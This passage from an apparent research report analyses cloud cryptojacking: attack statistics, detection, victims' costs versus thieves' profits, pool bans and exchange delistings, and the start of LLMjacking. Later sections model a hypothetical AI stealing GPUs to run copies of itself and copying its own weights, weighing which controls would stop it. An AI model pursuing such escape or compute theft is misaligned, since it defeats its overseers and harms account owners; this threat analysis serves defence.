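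Working from research by the security company Sysdig, Lang traced about 40 XMR to ten TeamTNT wallets. The coins were worth $8,100 in April 2022, and victims paid an estimated $53 for every dollar the gang made. Spread over 10,000 hijacked systems, the $8,100 comes to 81 cents each. The average may be so low because the gang lost most of the machines quickly, because the 10,000 is an exaggeration, or because Sysdig missed some wallets, which Lang thinks likely.

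Trend Micro's detections also suggest that TeamTNT was a small operation. From January to August 2021, Fuentes and colleagues recorded between 18 and 64 signals a month from machines contacting TeamTNT's servers, compared with more than 2,000 a month for its rivals Kinsing and 8220. These figures cover only attacks that Trend Micro could see, but they suggest that a gang's publicity is a poor guide to its size. In November 2021 TeamTNT announced that it was quitting, but Sysdig saw its scripts change again in 2022.

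### How many compromised accounts were mining?

The usual evidence is a series of reports from Google's cloud business. The first, *Threat Horizons* (2021), reported that 43 of 50 recently compromised instances (single rented machines), or 86%, were mining cryptocurrency. Even if Google had picked the 50 at random, a sample of that size would be consistent with a true share of about 74% to 93%.

The 86% figure is also weak evidence about stolen accounts. Weak or missing passwords let the attackers into 48% of the machines, and flaws in software the customer had installed let them into 26%. Leaked credentials accounted for 4%, or two machines.

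Google Cloud's *September 2022 Threat Horizons Report* (2022) reports that 65% of incidents in the second quarter of 2022 involved mining, but gives no sample size. Enzoic, which sells password security, summarises another edition in which about 60% of intruders mined cryptocurrency and about 24% tried to reach other systems.

Mining became less prominent in Google Cloud's threat reports after that. The contents list of *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H2 2025* (2025) has no chapter on it. The newest edition, *Cloud Threat Horizons Report H1 2026* (2026), has a chart of what attackers wanted, with no category for mining.

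| Edition | What it counted | Sample size given with the figure | Share mining |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | recently compromised machines on Google Cloud | 50 | 86% |
| September 2022 | incidents, April–June 2022 | none | 65% |
| Edition summarised by Enzoic | what intruders did after getting in | none | about 60% |
| H1 2026 | cloud incidents that Mandiant investigated, July–December 2025 | none | no category |

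The last row doesn't show that mining disappeared, because clients tend to call in Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, for serious breaches. A customer who finds a miner on a forgotten server is unlikely to hire it. Of the breaches Mandiant handled, 73% involved data theft. Another 5% involved attackers taking over cloud resources, but Google Cloud's examples are phishing pages and text-message scams rather than mining.

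In the same edition, Google Cloud describes miners still active among its own customers. It also reports that flaws in customers' software accounted for 44.5% of break-ins on Google Cloud in the second half of 2025, up from 2.9% in the first half, while weak or missing credentials fell from 47.1% to 27.2%. Google Cloud thinks its stronger default settings may have led attackers to target unpatched software instead.

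### How quickly attackers move

Google's 2021 report found that the fastest break-in happened about 30 minutes after a customer started a vulnerable machine, and that 40% took under eight hours. Google concluded that attackers were scanning its whole range of internet addresses rather than choosing particular customers.

Attackers also exploit new software flaws quickly. In the second half of 2025, miners appeared on Google Cloud machines about 48 hours after a flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites, was publicly disclosed. Google Cloud says the time between disclosure and attack had shrunk from weeks to days. Some mining gangs were already that fast in 2021. Fuentes and colleagues report that Kinsing was exploiting a flaw in Log4j, a very common piece of logging software, within two days of its disclosure that December.

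Attackers can also use a stolen key much later. Mandiant investigated a late 2025 break-in that used AWS keys probably exposed in 2022, when hackers attacked a company that stores passwords. The intruder may not have been a miner, but the case shows that a leaked key remains dangerous until its owner replaces it.

Attackers start mining almost immediately after breaking in. In the cases in Google's 2021 sample where the timing was known, 58% of the miners were downloaded within 22 seconds of the break-in. The attackers in the AWS campaign took longer, ten minutes, because they had to check quotas and order machines first, but a security team would have little chance of stopping either attack. Google advised avoiding putting vulnerable machines online or having software respond automatically.

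The thief's income depends most on how long the mining runs before it is discovered, and none of these reports measures that. Google Cloud's 2022 report says only that miners often expect to be found promptly and rely on attacking many victims. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives a median of 14 days before discovery for intrusions of all kinds, up from 11. That figure is a poor guide to mining, because long-running espionage and North Koreans hired under false identities drove much of the increase.

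At 2.2 cents per machine-hour, 280 hijacked machines would earn a thief about $2,070 in 14 days and $148 in one. Finding them after a day instead of two weeks would cut the thief's earnings by 93%.

A rival gang can also remove a miner before the server's owner does. Fuentes and colleagues saw the 8220 gang break into one server seven times within a few days. The Kinsing gang was already there and removed 8220's miner within 13 minutes each time. Miners can last much longer on cloud machines that companies leave running, unwatched, long after a project has ended.

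### Who notices a miner

A cloud provider can compare activity across its customers. AWS's engineers found the 2025 campaign because the same methods turned up in several accounts, a pattern no single customer could have seen. But AWS only warned the customers, because it regards stolen credentials as their responsibility, and the owners still had to delete the machines. Time to shutdown therefore includes the time the owner takes to read the warning and act on it, and the attackers' deletion setting was designed to lengthen that delay.

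Security software can recognise a mining program as it runs. Fuentes and colleagues found security software much less common on cloud servers than on office computers, and gave this as the reason some gangs had hardly changed their methods in years. Mining is even harder to detect on a machine the thief has newly ordered, because it runs whatever software the thief chose, with no monitoring unless the owner has arranged for it to be added automatically.

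The account's owner may notice the mining from a higher bill. In Trend Micro's test, a miner added $110 a month to the cost of one server, which a large company could easily miss. Hundreds of new machines are much harder to overlook, but an owner who waits for the monthly invoice could find them four weeks late. Google Cloud's *Threat Horizons Executive Snapshot* (2021) recommends automatic alerts for unusually high resource use.

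**Outsiders** find some cases too, as RedLock did at Tesla. None of these sources says what share of miners each group catches.

Even a timely warning may not get much attention. Fuentes and colleagues write that security teams give miners low priority because the miners seem harmless. Mandiant thinks this kind of prioritizing has become riskier, since intruders sometimes pass their access to more dangerous groups, such as ransomware gangs, in under 30 seconds.

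### What gives a miner away

The clearest sign of mining is a connection to a known mining pool. A miner has to receive work from somewhere, few businesses have any reason to contact a pool, and lists of pool addresses are public. AWS's tools raised alerts partly because of such connections, and Fuentes and colleagues recommend blocking the addresses.

Gangs can avoid the lists of known mining pools by sending the traffic through their own server, as TeamTNT did, so that the infected machine connects to an unknown address. A thief running an AI model on stolen machines would not need a mining pool, so this kind of alert would miss the theft.

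A processor that constantly runs at full load is another sign of mining. Fuentes and colleagues point out that a cloud server usually does the same job day after day, so its owner can set an alert for higher load than normal. TeamTNT responded by limiting how much of the processor its miners used.

Running the miner below full speed makes sense on the victim's existing servers, where a slow website might prompt somebody to investigate, but much less sense on machines the thief has ordered. Those usually cost the same per hour whether they are busy or idle, so running at half speed would halve the thief's income without reducing the bill. The extra machines are conspicuous anyway, so the thief does better to use them fully until somebody deletes them.

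For hijacked accounts, orders for machines are more useful evidence than the load on those machines. In 2025 the attackers logged in from an unusual network and place, made requests those users had never made before, and sent trial orders, which many organisations never use. AWS suggests treating trial orders as an early warning because they come before any machine starts. This is one of the few alerts that could arrive before the owner has paid for anything.

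Quotas limit theft even when nobody is monitoring the account. If the AWS attackers had been able to fill all 14 groups, they would have had almost 14,000 machines. Halving the quota reduces the thief's income as much as halving the time to shutdown, and it also limits the owner's loss. But customers want room to grow quickly, and a thief can use any part of the quota they leave unused.

Thieves can also get round quotas by persuading the provider to raise them, as the Nebraska fraudster Charles Parks did, or by using more accounts. Google's 2021 report describes fraudsters who got computing power through free trial credits and fake start-ups, and used it to inflate YouTube view counts. When Google blocked them, they quickly switched to another of its free programmes.

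### Why nobody knows how many miners go undetected

These figures cover only detected attacks. Google and AWS can't calculate what share of all attacks that is because they have no count of the undetected ones, such as attacks on a forgotten server or on a company that pays its cloud bill without checking it.

The same problem affects Google's 86% figure. Miners use a lot of power and make distinctive connections, so they are easier to find than someone quietly reading files. If only half of all compromised machines were mining, and Google found 90% of those but only 15% of the rest, miners would still make up 86% of what it found. Out of every 100 compromised machines, it would find 45 miners and seven or eight others. Mining could therefore be much less common than Google's figure suggests.

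Quiet intruders can keep their access for a long time. Google Cloud's 2026 report describes a group linked to Iran that kept its access to one victim for more than two years, and another linked to China that went unnoticed for at least 18 months. Both were stealing data, which adds far less to a cloud bill than stealing computing does. An intruder who took only a little computing from each of many accounts might last nearly as long.

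Google similarly warned in its September 2022 report that thieves who were using stolen credentials for expensive mining would be a worse problem if they quietly used the same access for something else. Security Boulevard's *Google Cybersecurity Action Team Threat Horizons Report #4 Is Out!* (2022) adds that relying on attackers to be noisy "is not a great strategy".

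## How large were the bills compared with the miners' profits?

Sysdig estimated that victims paid $53 for every dollar TeamTNT made, a figure Infosecurity Magazine used in its headline, *Crypto-Thieves Cost Victims 53 Times What They Make*. Sysdig based the estimate on experiments with rented machines, not on victims' bills.

### How Sysdig reached 53 to 1

Sysdig (2022) started with the roughly 40 XMR it had traced to the gang's ten wallets. Its table lists only nine of the wallets, with 39 XMR worth $8,120 at April 2022 prices, or about $208 a coin.

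Its researchers then tested many kinds of machine on AWS to estimate the cost of mining a single coin. The median was about $11,000. Larger machines mined faster, but their hourly price rose almost in proportion, so size made little difference. The rest is arithmetic:

39 XMR × $11,000 = $429,000

$429,000 ÷ $8,120 ≈ 53

Sysdig worked out the cost for each wallet in the same way. The largest had received 13.94 XMR, so its victims' cost appears as $153,340. The number of coins therefore cancels out, which leaves:

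cost ratio = cloud charge for mining one coin ÷ price of one coin = $11,000 ÷ $208 ≈ 53

This result doesn't depend on anything TeamTNT did. Sysdig thinks the total damage was much higher than its estimate, but any wallets it missed would raise only the total, not the ratio. Sysdig also calls the gang's $8,100 profit, although it is revenue before any expenses.

### What a higher price does to the ratio

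Monero was worth $394 at the end of November 2026, according to finanzen.ch. If mining a coin still cost $11,000, the ratio of cost to value would have fallen to 28. At the January 2026 record price of $799, it would have been 14.

But the network's growth has also made each coin more expensive to mine. In January 2022 the network's hash rate was about 3.49 billion tries per second, according to *Bitcoin, Ethereum, Monero Hashrates Tap Lifetime Highs* (2022). That April it was issuing about 458 XMR a day, according to the project's own site, Monero (2022). Each new coin therefore took about 660 billion tries. By October 2026 the hash rate was 7.17 billion tries per second and the daily issue was 432 XMR, so a coin took about 1.4 trillion tries, more than twice as many.

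The table scales Sysdig's $11,000 by the number of tries per coin. The hash rates for January and May 2026 come from CoinWarz.

| Date | Monero's price | Tries per second | Charge per coin | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 (hash rate from January) | $208 | 3.49 billion | $11,000 | 53 |
| January 2026 (record price and record hash rate) | $799 | 7.54 billion | $25,200 | 32 |
| May 2026 | $388 | 6.52 billion | $21,800 | 56 |
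| October–November 2026 | $394 | 7.17 billion | $24,000 | 61 |

Monero's price nearly doubled between April 2022 and November 2026, but its hash rate doubled too, so the ratio of bills to miners' profits rose slightly. The ratio dropped sharply only during the January price spike.

These figures are rough. The hash rate varies a lot, and Kryptex's *Monero XMR Network Hashrate* put it at only 4.91 billion on 25 July 2026, which would give a ratio of 42 at November's price. The table also uses the number of tries a dollar bought on AWS in 2022. Newer processors probably provide more tries per dollar, which would lower the ratio.

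### What the $11,000 measures

At Sysdig's rate, renting the equivalent of a fast desktop processor (22,000 tries per second) costs about $1.32 an hour. That price covers the provider's buildings, staff, idle machines and profit as well as the hardware and electricity. The owner of an infected desktop pays only for electricity, about 2 to 4 cents an hour for 200 watts at 10 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour. The thief earns 2.2 cents an hour in either case, so each dollar the thief earns costs the victim about $1 to $2 on a computer the victim owns and about $60 on a rented one.

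A cloud provider's own loss falls between the bill and the miners' profit. If the machine would otherwise have stood idle, the provider loses little more than the electricity and some wear. If it had to turn away a paying customer, it loses that customer's rent. For a hypothetical provider whose costs are half its list price, Sysdig's figure of 53 would fall to about 27.

Sysdig's method also treats every coin as if somebody had rented a machine to mine it. TeamTNT mostly took over servers that their owners were already paying for, and many servers cost the same whether they are busy or idle. Mining can still raise the bill, as it did in Trend Micro's test, but some of TeamTNT's victims probably paid nothing extra. So the $430,000 is better understood as the rental value of the computing the gang used.

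### Ho Jun Jia and Charles Parks

Prosecutors and police gave figures in two fraud cases. In 2017 Ho Jun Jia, a Singaporean, forged American driving licences for members of a dark web forum in exchange for the personal details of 70 people, including Marc Merrill, co-founder of the video-game company Riot Games. Ho took over Merrill's American Express account, opened an AWS account in Merrill's name and bought about US$5.2 million of computing between November 2017 and January 2018, according to The Star's *S'porean jailed for using identities of two, including Riot Games co-founder* (2022). He also got about US$250,000 of computing from Google.

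AWS kept supplying Ho after he left a bill of US$1.8 million unpaid. It suspended the account in January 2018, after its emails asking "Merrill" for payment had repeatedly failed, according to Singapore Police Force's *Crime Files* (2024). US prosecutors alleged in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Citizen of Singapore indicted in scheme to steal cloud computing power* that he was briefly one of AWS's largest users by volume of data. He later tried the same scheme on AWS under another man's name and got US$21 worth of computing.

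By March 2018 Ho had mined 1,468 Ether. He sold 203 of them for about S$350,000 and spent the money on gambling and personal expenses. The computing was worth about S$7.5 million, so the ratio depends on which coins count:

- S$7.5 million ÷ S$350,000 ≈ 21, counting only the coins he sold
- S$7.5 million ÷ S$2.5 million ≈ 3, counting all the coins at his average sale price.

The ratio of 21 overstates the waste because the same computing also produced the 1,265 coins he kept. The ratio of 3 may be too low because nobody knows what he could have sold those coins for.

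Parks's ratio of bills to profits, about 3.5, is close to the lower figure for Ho. In a video quoted by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of New York, he boasted of spending ten days writing a mining script and not working for the rest of the year. The court ordered him to forfeit $500,000 and his Mercedes.

Both ratios are far below Sysdig's 53, most likely because both men mined Ether, which could be mined efficiently on graphics processors. Ho and Parks could order the machines they wanted, although neither case record describes the ones they chose. TeamTNT had to use whatever machines it broke into, and most of those probably lacked graphics processors. Ether's price also affected the ratios.

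Nobody could repeat those thefts today, because Ethereum no longer pays miners. Mining is now most wasteful on the type of machine that runs large AI models. The A100 graphics processors in hijacked Ray clusters rent for $3 to $4 an hour, and if they mine Monero as badly as the one A100 model CoinCalculators lists, the owner loses $600 to $800 for every dollar the thief makes.

### Free accounts and the 750 to 1 estimate

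Some thieves use computing that providers give away. An operation that Sysdig named PURPLEURCHIN opened free accounts in bulk on GitHub, Heroku and similar services, which let programmers build and run software on the providers' machines. A free GitHub account came with 2,000 minutes of computing a month, or about 33 hours. Morin (2022), in *The Discovery of a Massive Cryptomining Operation Leveraging GitHub Actions*, estimated that each free account cost GitHub $15 a month and other providers $7 to $10.

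She then calculated that the operation would need several thousand free GitHub accounts to earn $137, apparently the price of one Monero coin. The same computing would have cost a paying customer about $103,000 at GitHub's cheapest rate, or about $750 for every dollar earned. This case is hypothetical, because PURPLEURCHIN was mining Tidecoin and other obscure coins, and Morin does not report what it earned from them.

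The actual cost was much smaller, at least on the evidence Morin had. Sysdig found more than 30 GitHub accounts, 2,000 on Heroku and 900 on a service called Buddy. At Morin's rates, these would have cost the providers about $21,000 to $29,000 a month, even if every account had used its full allowance. Morin writes that abuse on that scale may not cost a provider much.

Sysdig had seen only part of the operation. Unit 42's *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources* reports more than 130,000 accounts, including 100,723 on Heroku, and says the operators were creating three to five GitHub accounts a minute at their peak in November 2022. At Morin's rates, one month's full allowance on all 130,000 would have cost between $0.9 million and $2 million. Some accounts also ran up bills that the operators never paid, probably using fake or stolen card details. One of the largest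 unpaid balances Unit 42 found was $190, although it suspected others were much larger. The report gives no total for losses or income, so nobody can calculate PURPLEURCHIN's actual cost ratio.

### Why the thief's income is a poor guide to the damage

| Case | Cost of the computing | Thief's income | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infected desktop, one hour in late 2026 | 2–4 cents of electricity | 2.2 cents | 1–2 |
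| Ho, all coins mined | US$5.4 million | about US$1.8 million | 3 |
| Parks | over $3.5 million | nearly $1 million | 3.5 |
| Ho, coins sold | US$5.4 million | about US$250,000 | 21 |
| TeamTNT, Sysdig's estimate | $430,000 | $8,100 | 53 |
| One Monero coin mined on free GitHub accounts, Morin's estimate | $103,000 | $137 | 750 |

Parks earned more than 120 times as much as TeamTNT's known wallets received, but the computing he took was worth only about eight times as much as what TeamTNT took. The coin's price and how well the machines mine it affect only the thief's income. If Monero's price halved, a thief mining it on a hijacked cloud account would earn half as much, but the account's owner would get the same bill.

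For the same reason, no single multiplier can convert criminals' income into victims' losses. Multiplying the $58 million that Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil traced to mining malware by Sysdig's figure of 53 gives about $3 billion in damage. But much of that malware ran on victims' own computers, so they paid for electricity rather than cloud machines. Their losses were probably a small fraction of what the multiplier implies, though older computers use more power for each coin than the desktop in the table.

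### Costs that never appear on the bill

Infosecurity Magazine lists other harms from mining, including faster wear on hardware, slower servers, disrupted services for customers and damage to the victim's reputation. Adding hardware wear to a cloud bill would count it twice, because the rent already covers it. Disruption is separate, and Fuentes and colleagues rated it as a greater harm than the bill.

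Cleaning up can also cost more than the computing. If TeamTNT really took over 10,000 systems, Sysdig's $430,000 comes to $43 each. One hour of a technician's time per system, at $43 an hour, would double the damage. Besides removing the miner, the owner has to find out how the intruder got in and what else they did. Morin cites a group called APT32, which installed miners on victims' networks in 2020 to distract attention from its spying.

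Abuse of free accounts affects people who were never hacked. Morin expects providers to pass the cost on through higher prices, and paying customers may get slower service. Providers have also made free trials harder to get, for example by asking for a credit card, which inconveniences honest programmers too.

The cost of Ho's fraud also included the work of the FBI, the US Justice Department, the Singapore police and Singapore's Attorney General's Chambers in investigating and prosecuting him. The Singapore police began investigating in March 2019 and arrested him that September, more than a year and a half after AWS had suspended his account. They traced him by searching bank records and linking one of his user names to his social media accounts, with help from AWS and Google. Ho pleaded guilty in March 2022, and that June a judge sentenced him to ten years in prison for the fraud and other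 offences, including drug use. He had not repaid any of the money.

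## Where could the money be stopped, and what changes if nothing has to be sold?

A thief who mines cryptocurrency on a stolen machine depends on other people's services to make money from it. A pool has to accept and credit the work, the coins need a wallet, and an exchange or private buyer has to swap them for something the thief can spend. Criminals who mined through web pages also needed a company such as Coinhive to supply the script. Any of these services is a cash-out point if the thief has to use it and its operator can refuse.

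| Service | Who can refuse | What they can see |
|---|---|---|
| Script provider | the company that supplies the script | the account key, and any complaints about it |
| Mining pool | the pool's operator | the wallet address, and how many machines connect with it |
| Wallet | nobody, unless a company holds the coins for the thief | nothing |
| Exchange | the company that runs it | the customer, but not where Monero coins came from |

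Anyone can create a Monero address for free, and Monero's developers have no way to block one. Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil found a campaign with 304 wallets and other identifiers, and Cisco Talos describes an operator called Vivin who rotated between several addresses. Vivin also posted one of these addresses on forums and social media, so an address can help investigators find a person even though nobody can block it.

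Monero's community could do no more than help the victims. It set up a Malware Response Workgroup in 2018, with plans for live chat and volunteers (Coinspeaker, *Monero Community Launches New Website to Battle Mining and Ransomware Attacks*). *Introducing the Monero Malware Response Workgroup Website* (Ehrenhofer, 2018) notes that charities such as UNICEF Australia let supporters mine for them by visiting a web page. Blocking all browser mining would have blocked those pages too.

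### What happened when Coinhive closed a key

In March 2018 Coinhive generally acted on a complaint only if it came from the owner of the hacked site, according to KrebsOnSecurity. It then cancelled the key in the page's code, which stopped the hacker's pay, but visitors' browsers went on mining and Coinhive kept all the coins instead of its usual 30%. Coinhive blamed the way its servers stored keys and said it was working on a fix. Troy Mursch, a security researcher who tracked the service, thought Coinhive had no incentive to police the abuse.

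Coinhive later changed its system to stop profiting from cancelled keys. Mursch told KrebsOnSecurity (2019) that most of the criminals then moved to pools with much lower fees. It isn't obvious why the change would make them leave, since a cancelled key had never paid the hacker anything, but Coinhive's 30% fee was reason enough. Eskandari and colleagues similarly thought that Coinhive's users had moved to lesser-known services because companies were blocking it. By the time Coinhive closed, Monero was worth less than $50, so hackers had much less reason to move to a rival.

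### Two campaigns that lost their wallets

Three mining pools (crypto-pool, dwarfpool and minexmr) paid out about 92% of the Monero that Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil traced to malware. If all three had refused the criminals' wallets, most of that income would have stopped, at least until the criminals found other pools. In September 2018 the researchers reported the wallets of Freebuf, the largest campaign, to the biggest pools, with evidence that malware was using those wallets.

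In October minexmr banned two of the wallets. Its operator told the researchers that they had connected from 5,352 and 8,099 internet addresses. Together they had mined 1,646 XMR, about 1% of the campaign's total earnings. The gang moved to another pool, ppxmr, which it had used earlier that year, and seems to have kept the same wallets. The payments it received then fell until the campaign had nearly stopped.

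Monero also changed its mining algorithm on 18 October, so the test can't show how much of the fall the ban caused. The algorithm change probably contributed more. Freebuf's malware reached its pools through web addresses that the gang controlled, and one of those addresses had already switched from one pool to another. The gang could therefore send its machines to a new pool without touching them, but a new algorithm meant updating the mining program on every machine.

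The second campaign, USA-138, survived the same two setbacks that almost ended the first. Minexmr banned one of its wallets after the researchers' report, and the gang moved to crypto-pool, which was still paying it after the algorithm change because the gang had kept its miners up to date. With only two campaigns and no comparison group, this is better evidence of how well each gang looked after its machines than of how well bans work.

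### Why pools hesitate

Some pools refused to ban any wallet the researchers reported. Minexmr was the most helpful, but it acted only on the number of connections to a wallet, regardless of the evidence of malware. This rule protects honest miners from false accusations, but it also lets a gang avoid a ban by sending all its work through a proxy, an intermediary server, so that the pool sees a single machine. Hiveon, another pool, bans miners for using proxies and freezes their next payout (Nazar, *Hiveon Pool Rules*), but it has to detect the proxy first.

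Criminals shared the names of tolerant pools on underground forums, and one advertised a private pool with the promise "In my pool there is no ban by multiple connections." Pools also earn fees from the miners they would ban. The wallets in the study received about $47 million from crypto-pool alone. At a fee of 1%, the top of the range among Monero pools today, the pool would have earned nearly half a million dollars.

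Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil conclude that reporting wallets is not an effective countermeasure, because at least the main mining pools would have to cooperate. About half the campaigns they studied had used more than one pool. They suggest regulating pools by law and rewarding those that publish their payments.

The Smominru botnet shows how quickly a well-run gang can recover from a wallet ban. Proofpoint lists the wallet that minexmr banned as in use until 13 January 2018, and its replacement, at the same pool, from the following day. The gang may have lost a third of its botnet, but to Proofpoint's sinkhole rather than the ban. A new wallet address is free and only has to be sent to the infected machines, so a ban does the most damage to gangs that have lost control of their machines.

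### Turning the pools' rules against botnets

In 2025 Akamai published a method for cutting off a mining botnet without the pool operator's cooperation. Pools check the answers that miners send in, and since wrong answers waste their computing power, most will temporarily ban an address that sends too many. Akamai's researchers posed as an infected machine and connected to a proxy that helped hide a gang's botnet from the pool. They sent wrong answers through the proxy until the pool banned it, which cut off every machine behind it.

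They tried this on a campaign that had been running for six years. The output of its main proxy dropped to zero from 3.3 million hashes per second, about as many as 150 fast desktop processors make. Akamai estimates that the campaign's income fell by 76%, from almost $50,000 a year to $12,000. These are yearly rates calculated from the mining speed at the time, and Akamai doesn't say how long the campaign stayed at the lower rate.

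A second campaign connected to its pool without a proxy, so the researchers triggered a different pool rule, which bans a wallet for an hour if too many machines use it at once. Mining stopped while they kept triggering the ban and recovered when they stopped. The campaign was making only 22,000 hashes per second, about as many as one fast desktop processor.

The same methods could hurt honest miners. Akamai argues that an honest miner can recover quickly by changing an address, while a criminal has to change the whole botnet. That is true of a neglected botnet, but Smominru's operators needed only a day to change theirs.

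### What happened when exchanges dropped Monero

An exchange knows who its customers are, but Monero conceals where a coin has been, so the exchange can't easily tell coins mined on stolen computers from those mined honestly. Exchanges under pressure from regulators have therefore dropped Monero for all customers. OKX announced its delisting at the end of 2023, and Binance announced its own on 6 February 2024. Monero's price then fell more than 15% within three hours, according to ForkLog (2024), and reached $114.26, its lowest since June 2022, according to CoinDesk (2024).

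*Are The Regulators Winning The Fight With Anonymity-Enhancing Coins?* (Renwick and Gleasure, 2026) estimated how much of the fall was due to Binance. It used the synthetic control method, which combines other assets into a stand-in for Monero to estimate what the price would have done without the announcement. It found a significant drop with no immediate recovery.

A lower price also drives out some honest miners, which leaves thieves a larger share of the coins and offsets part of their loss. And delistings haven't kept the price down. Many more exchanges dropped Monero in 2025, yet by January 2026 it was worth seven times its February 2024 low.

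Thieves could still sell their coins elsewhere. Monero's developers responded to Binance by pointing users to other exchanges, to decentralised exchanges (software that matches buyers and sellers without a company holding the coins), and to atomic swaps, in which two people trade different currencies directly. These options may be slower or give a worse rate, but thieves who mined their coins for almost nothing can accept a bad rate.

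### Arrests

Arrests take much longer than bans, but they can remove the person running the operation. In January 2024 Ukrainian police arrested a 29-year-old in Mykolaiv on suspicion of mining more than $2 million in cryptocurrency over two years on an American cloud provider's servers, according to The Record's *Ukrainian arrested for infecting US cloud provider with cryptomining malware*. The provider had told Europol about the hijacked accounts in January 2023, according to SecurityWeek's *Hacker Behind $2 Million Cryptocurrency Mining Scheme Arrested in Ukraine*. If the police have the dates right, the mining continued for about a year after that report.

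The evidence in that case started with the hijacked accounts, and neither report of it mentions a mining pool or exchange. Exchanges also didn't stop Charles Parks, the Nebraska fraudster, from converting his coins into money for a luxury car. But converting coins leaves records, and bank records helped the Singapore police identify Ho Jun Jia.

### An AI that has nothing to sell

An AI that took over a cluster of GPUs to run copies of itself would not need a mining pool to accept its work or an exchange to buy the result, because it would use the computing power directly. Banning a wallet, delisting a coin or changing a mining algorithm would have no effect on it.

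An AI that used stolen compute to run itself would not need to sell anything, which seems to remove most of the defences against mining. Those defences were weak, though. Gangs replaced banned wallets within days, exchanges dropped Monero without stopping the trade in it, and Smominru and Freebuf suffered their worst losses when they also had other problems. Losing the evidence that mining leaves behind would matter more. An AI running itself would leave no public record like the mining pools' lists of payments, so outsiders would depend on what cloud providers and victims noticed and chose to publish.

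Timing would also matter more, because nobody can take back computing that an AI has already used. A mining pool can hold back coins after the work is done, as Hiveon does when it freezes a payout. When Coinhive closed, it kept every balance below 0.02 XMR, about a dollar at the time. Banning a miner after three months therefore still costs the thief any unpaid coins, while shutting down an AI after three months affects only what it does next.

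### What the AI might still need to buy

An AI could use stolen machines without selling anything and still need money for things like stolen passwords, web addresses, phone numbers for verifying new accounts, or people to do jobs it can't do itself. Some purchases would be cheap: about 130 fast desktop processors mining Monero at late-2026 prices would cover the $67 a day that Konoth and colleagues cite for renting 10,000 infected computers.

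If the AI mined to pay for its purchases, it would need a mining pool, which could refuse to serve it. But a 130-machine operation is tiny next to those behind the wallets that minexmr banned, each of which was used by thousands of IP addresses. The AI also wouldn't need an exchange if the seller accepted Monero directly. It could steal coins instead of mining them, which was far more profitable for the Smominru gang, or sell access to AI models, as thieves have done since 2024. Pools and exchanges could make these purchases harder, but they would probably not stop an AI that needed only a few hundred dollars.

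### Who else could refuse

Even an AI that buys nothing needs a way into somebody's machines, processors that can run it, and either a copy of its model or a company that will run the model for it, all of which other people control.

**Credential issuers.** A cloud provider or its customer can cancel a stolen key, but this works only if someone notices the theft and finds every key and user account the intruder has created. Canceling keys also doesn't stop break-ins through unpatched software, the most common kind on Google Cloud in late 2025.

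**GPU quotas.** A limit on GPUs would affect an AI more than a miner, because a miner can use ordinary processors instead. How well the limit works depends on how carefully requests to raise it are checked. Parks got larger allotments by posing as companies with names like "MultiMillionaire LLC", according to Bitcoinist. Quotas also don't protect clusters whose GPUs are already running, such as the Ray clusters that attackers reached in 2025.

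**Model providers.** An AI agent may run on a small server and send every request to a company that runs the model. If the agent uses a stolen API key, the company can revoke the key and cut off the agent's access. This is much more effective than when Coinhive cancelled a key, because the browsers kept mining. It is also more effective than a ban from a mining pool, because a miner can choose from dozens of pools, while only the developer and a few partners may run a particular closed model. But the agent can carry on if it has another key or can switch to another model, and it doesn't need the company at all if it has its own copy of the model.

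**Hosts of model weights.** A website that hosts the weights (the trained parameters) of an open-weight model can delete them, but it can't delete the copies people have already downloaded. Five days after GitLab removed the Ray attackers' account, they were using GitHub, and finding another copy of a popular model would be at least as easy. For a closed model, the developer's security matters most, because the AI would first have to copy its weights out of the developer's systems.

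Weights are also much larger than a mining program, which can arrive within seconds of a break-in. Copying the 240-gigabyte archive that the Ray attackers could reach would take about 32 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, although links inside data centres are often much faster. A transfer of that size gives the victim a chance to notice the theft before the AI starts running, unless the stolen machines already hold a model it can use.

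### Theft that doesn't follow a coin's price

A miner's income from a stolen machine rises and falls with the price of the coin. For someone who runs a model on the machine, the gain is whatever the model produces, or at least the rent they would otherwise have paid. The two can be compared for one hour on a graphics processor of the kind that rents for $3 to $4:

gain from mining Monero ≈ half a cent

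gain from running a model ≈ up to $3 to $4, if the thief would have rented the processor anyway

The cost ratio therefore falls from several hundred to about one. A fall in Monero's price helped put Coinhive out of business, but a similar fall would give an AI using stolen compute to run itself no reason to stop. Charts of coin prices and attacks, like the one Nick Biasini of Talos made for mining, would not help predict this kind of theft either.

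For a person who wants to run a model, the price of renting GPUs matters instead. Lower rent makes stealing them less worthwhile, since the thief saves less. An AI that has no money, or that no provider will accept as a customer, can't rent GPUs at any price, so lower rent would not reduce its reasons to steal.

Coin prices could still affect such an AI indirectly. When Monero's price is high, more gangs have a reason to break into servers the AI might be running on, and the scripts they use to remove rival miners could stop the AI too.

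## What has the theft of access to AI models shown since 2024?

Since 2024 many thieves have used stolen accounts to run AI models instead of mining cryptocurrency. The security company Sysdig named this LLMjacking, after large language models (LLMs), which read and write text.

The thief needs an API key or the credentials of a cloud account that can use a model. The companies that run models charge by the token, a short piece of text such as a word or part of one, and they charge more for tokens the model writes (output) than for tokens the customer sends (input). A stolen key costs its owner nothing until somebody uses it, whereas a rented machine costs money even when idle.

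When someone steals access to an AI model, the model runs on the provider's computers, so the account owner has no mining program or overloaded processor to notice. The thief's requests go to the same address as the owner's, with the same valid key. According to ADMIN Magazine's *Sysdig Report Highlights LLMjacking and Other Security Threats*, Sysdig considers mining fairly easy to spot from processor use. That method doesn't help the owner detect stolen model access.

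### The $46,000 a day that nobody paid

*LLMjacking* (Brucato, 2024), written for Sysdig in May 2024, described the first case. The attackers took cloud credentials from a server running an outdated version of Laravel, a toolkit for building websites. Their script tested credentials against ten AI services, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and the big cloud providers. The tests only established which models each credential could run and generated no useful text.

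The script also referred to a reverse proxy, a server that holds a collection of keys and uses them to forward customers' requests without revealing the keys. Brucato took this as a sign that the attackers meant to sell access.

He reported no bill. He calculated instead what the attack could have cost in a day on Claude 2, an Anthropic model that the victim could use through Bedrock, Amazon's service for running other companies' models. A thousand input tokens cost $0.008 and a thousand output tokens $0.024, an average of $0.016. The starting quota was 500,000 tokens a minute in each region (a group of data centres), and he assumed that the thief used four regions:

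500 × $0.016 = $8 a minute in one region

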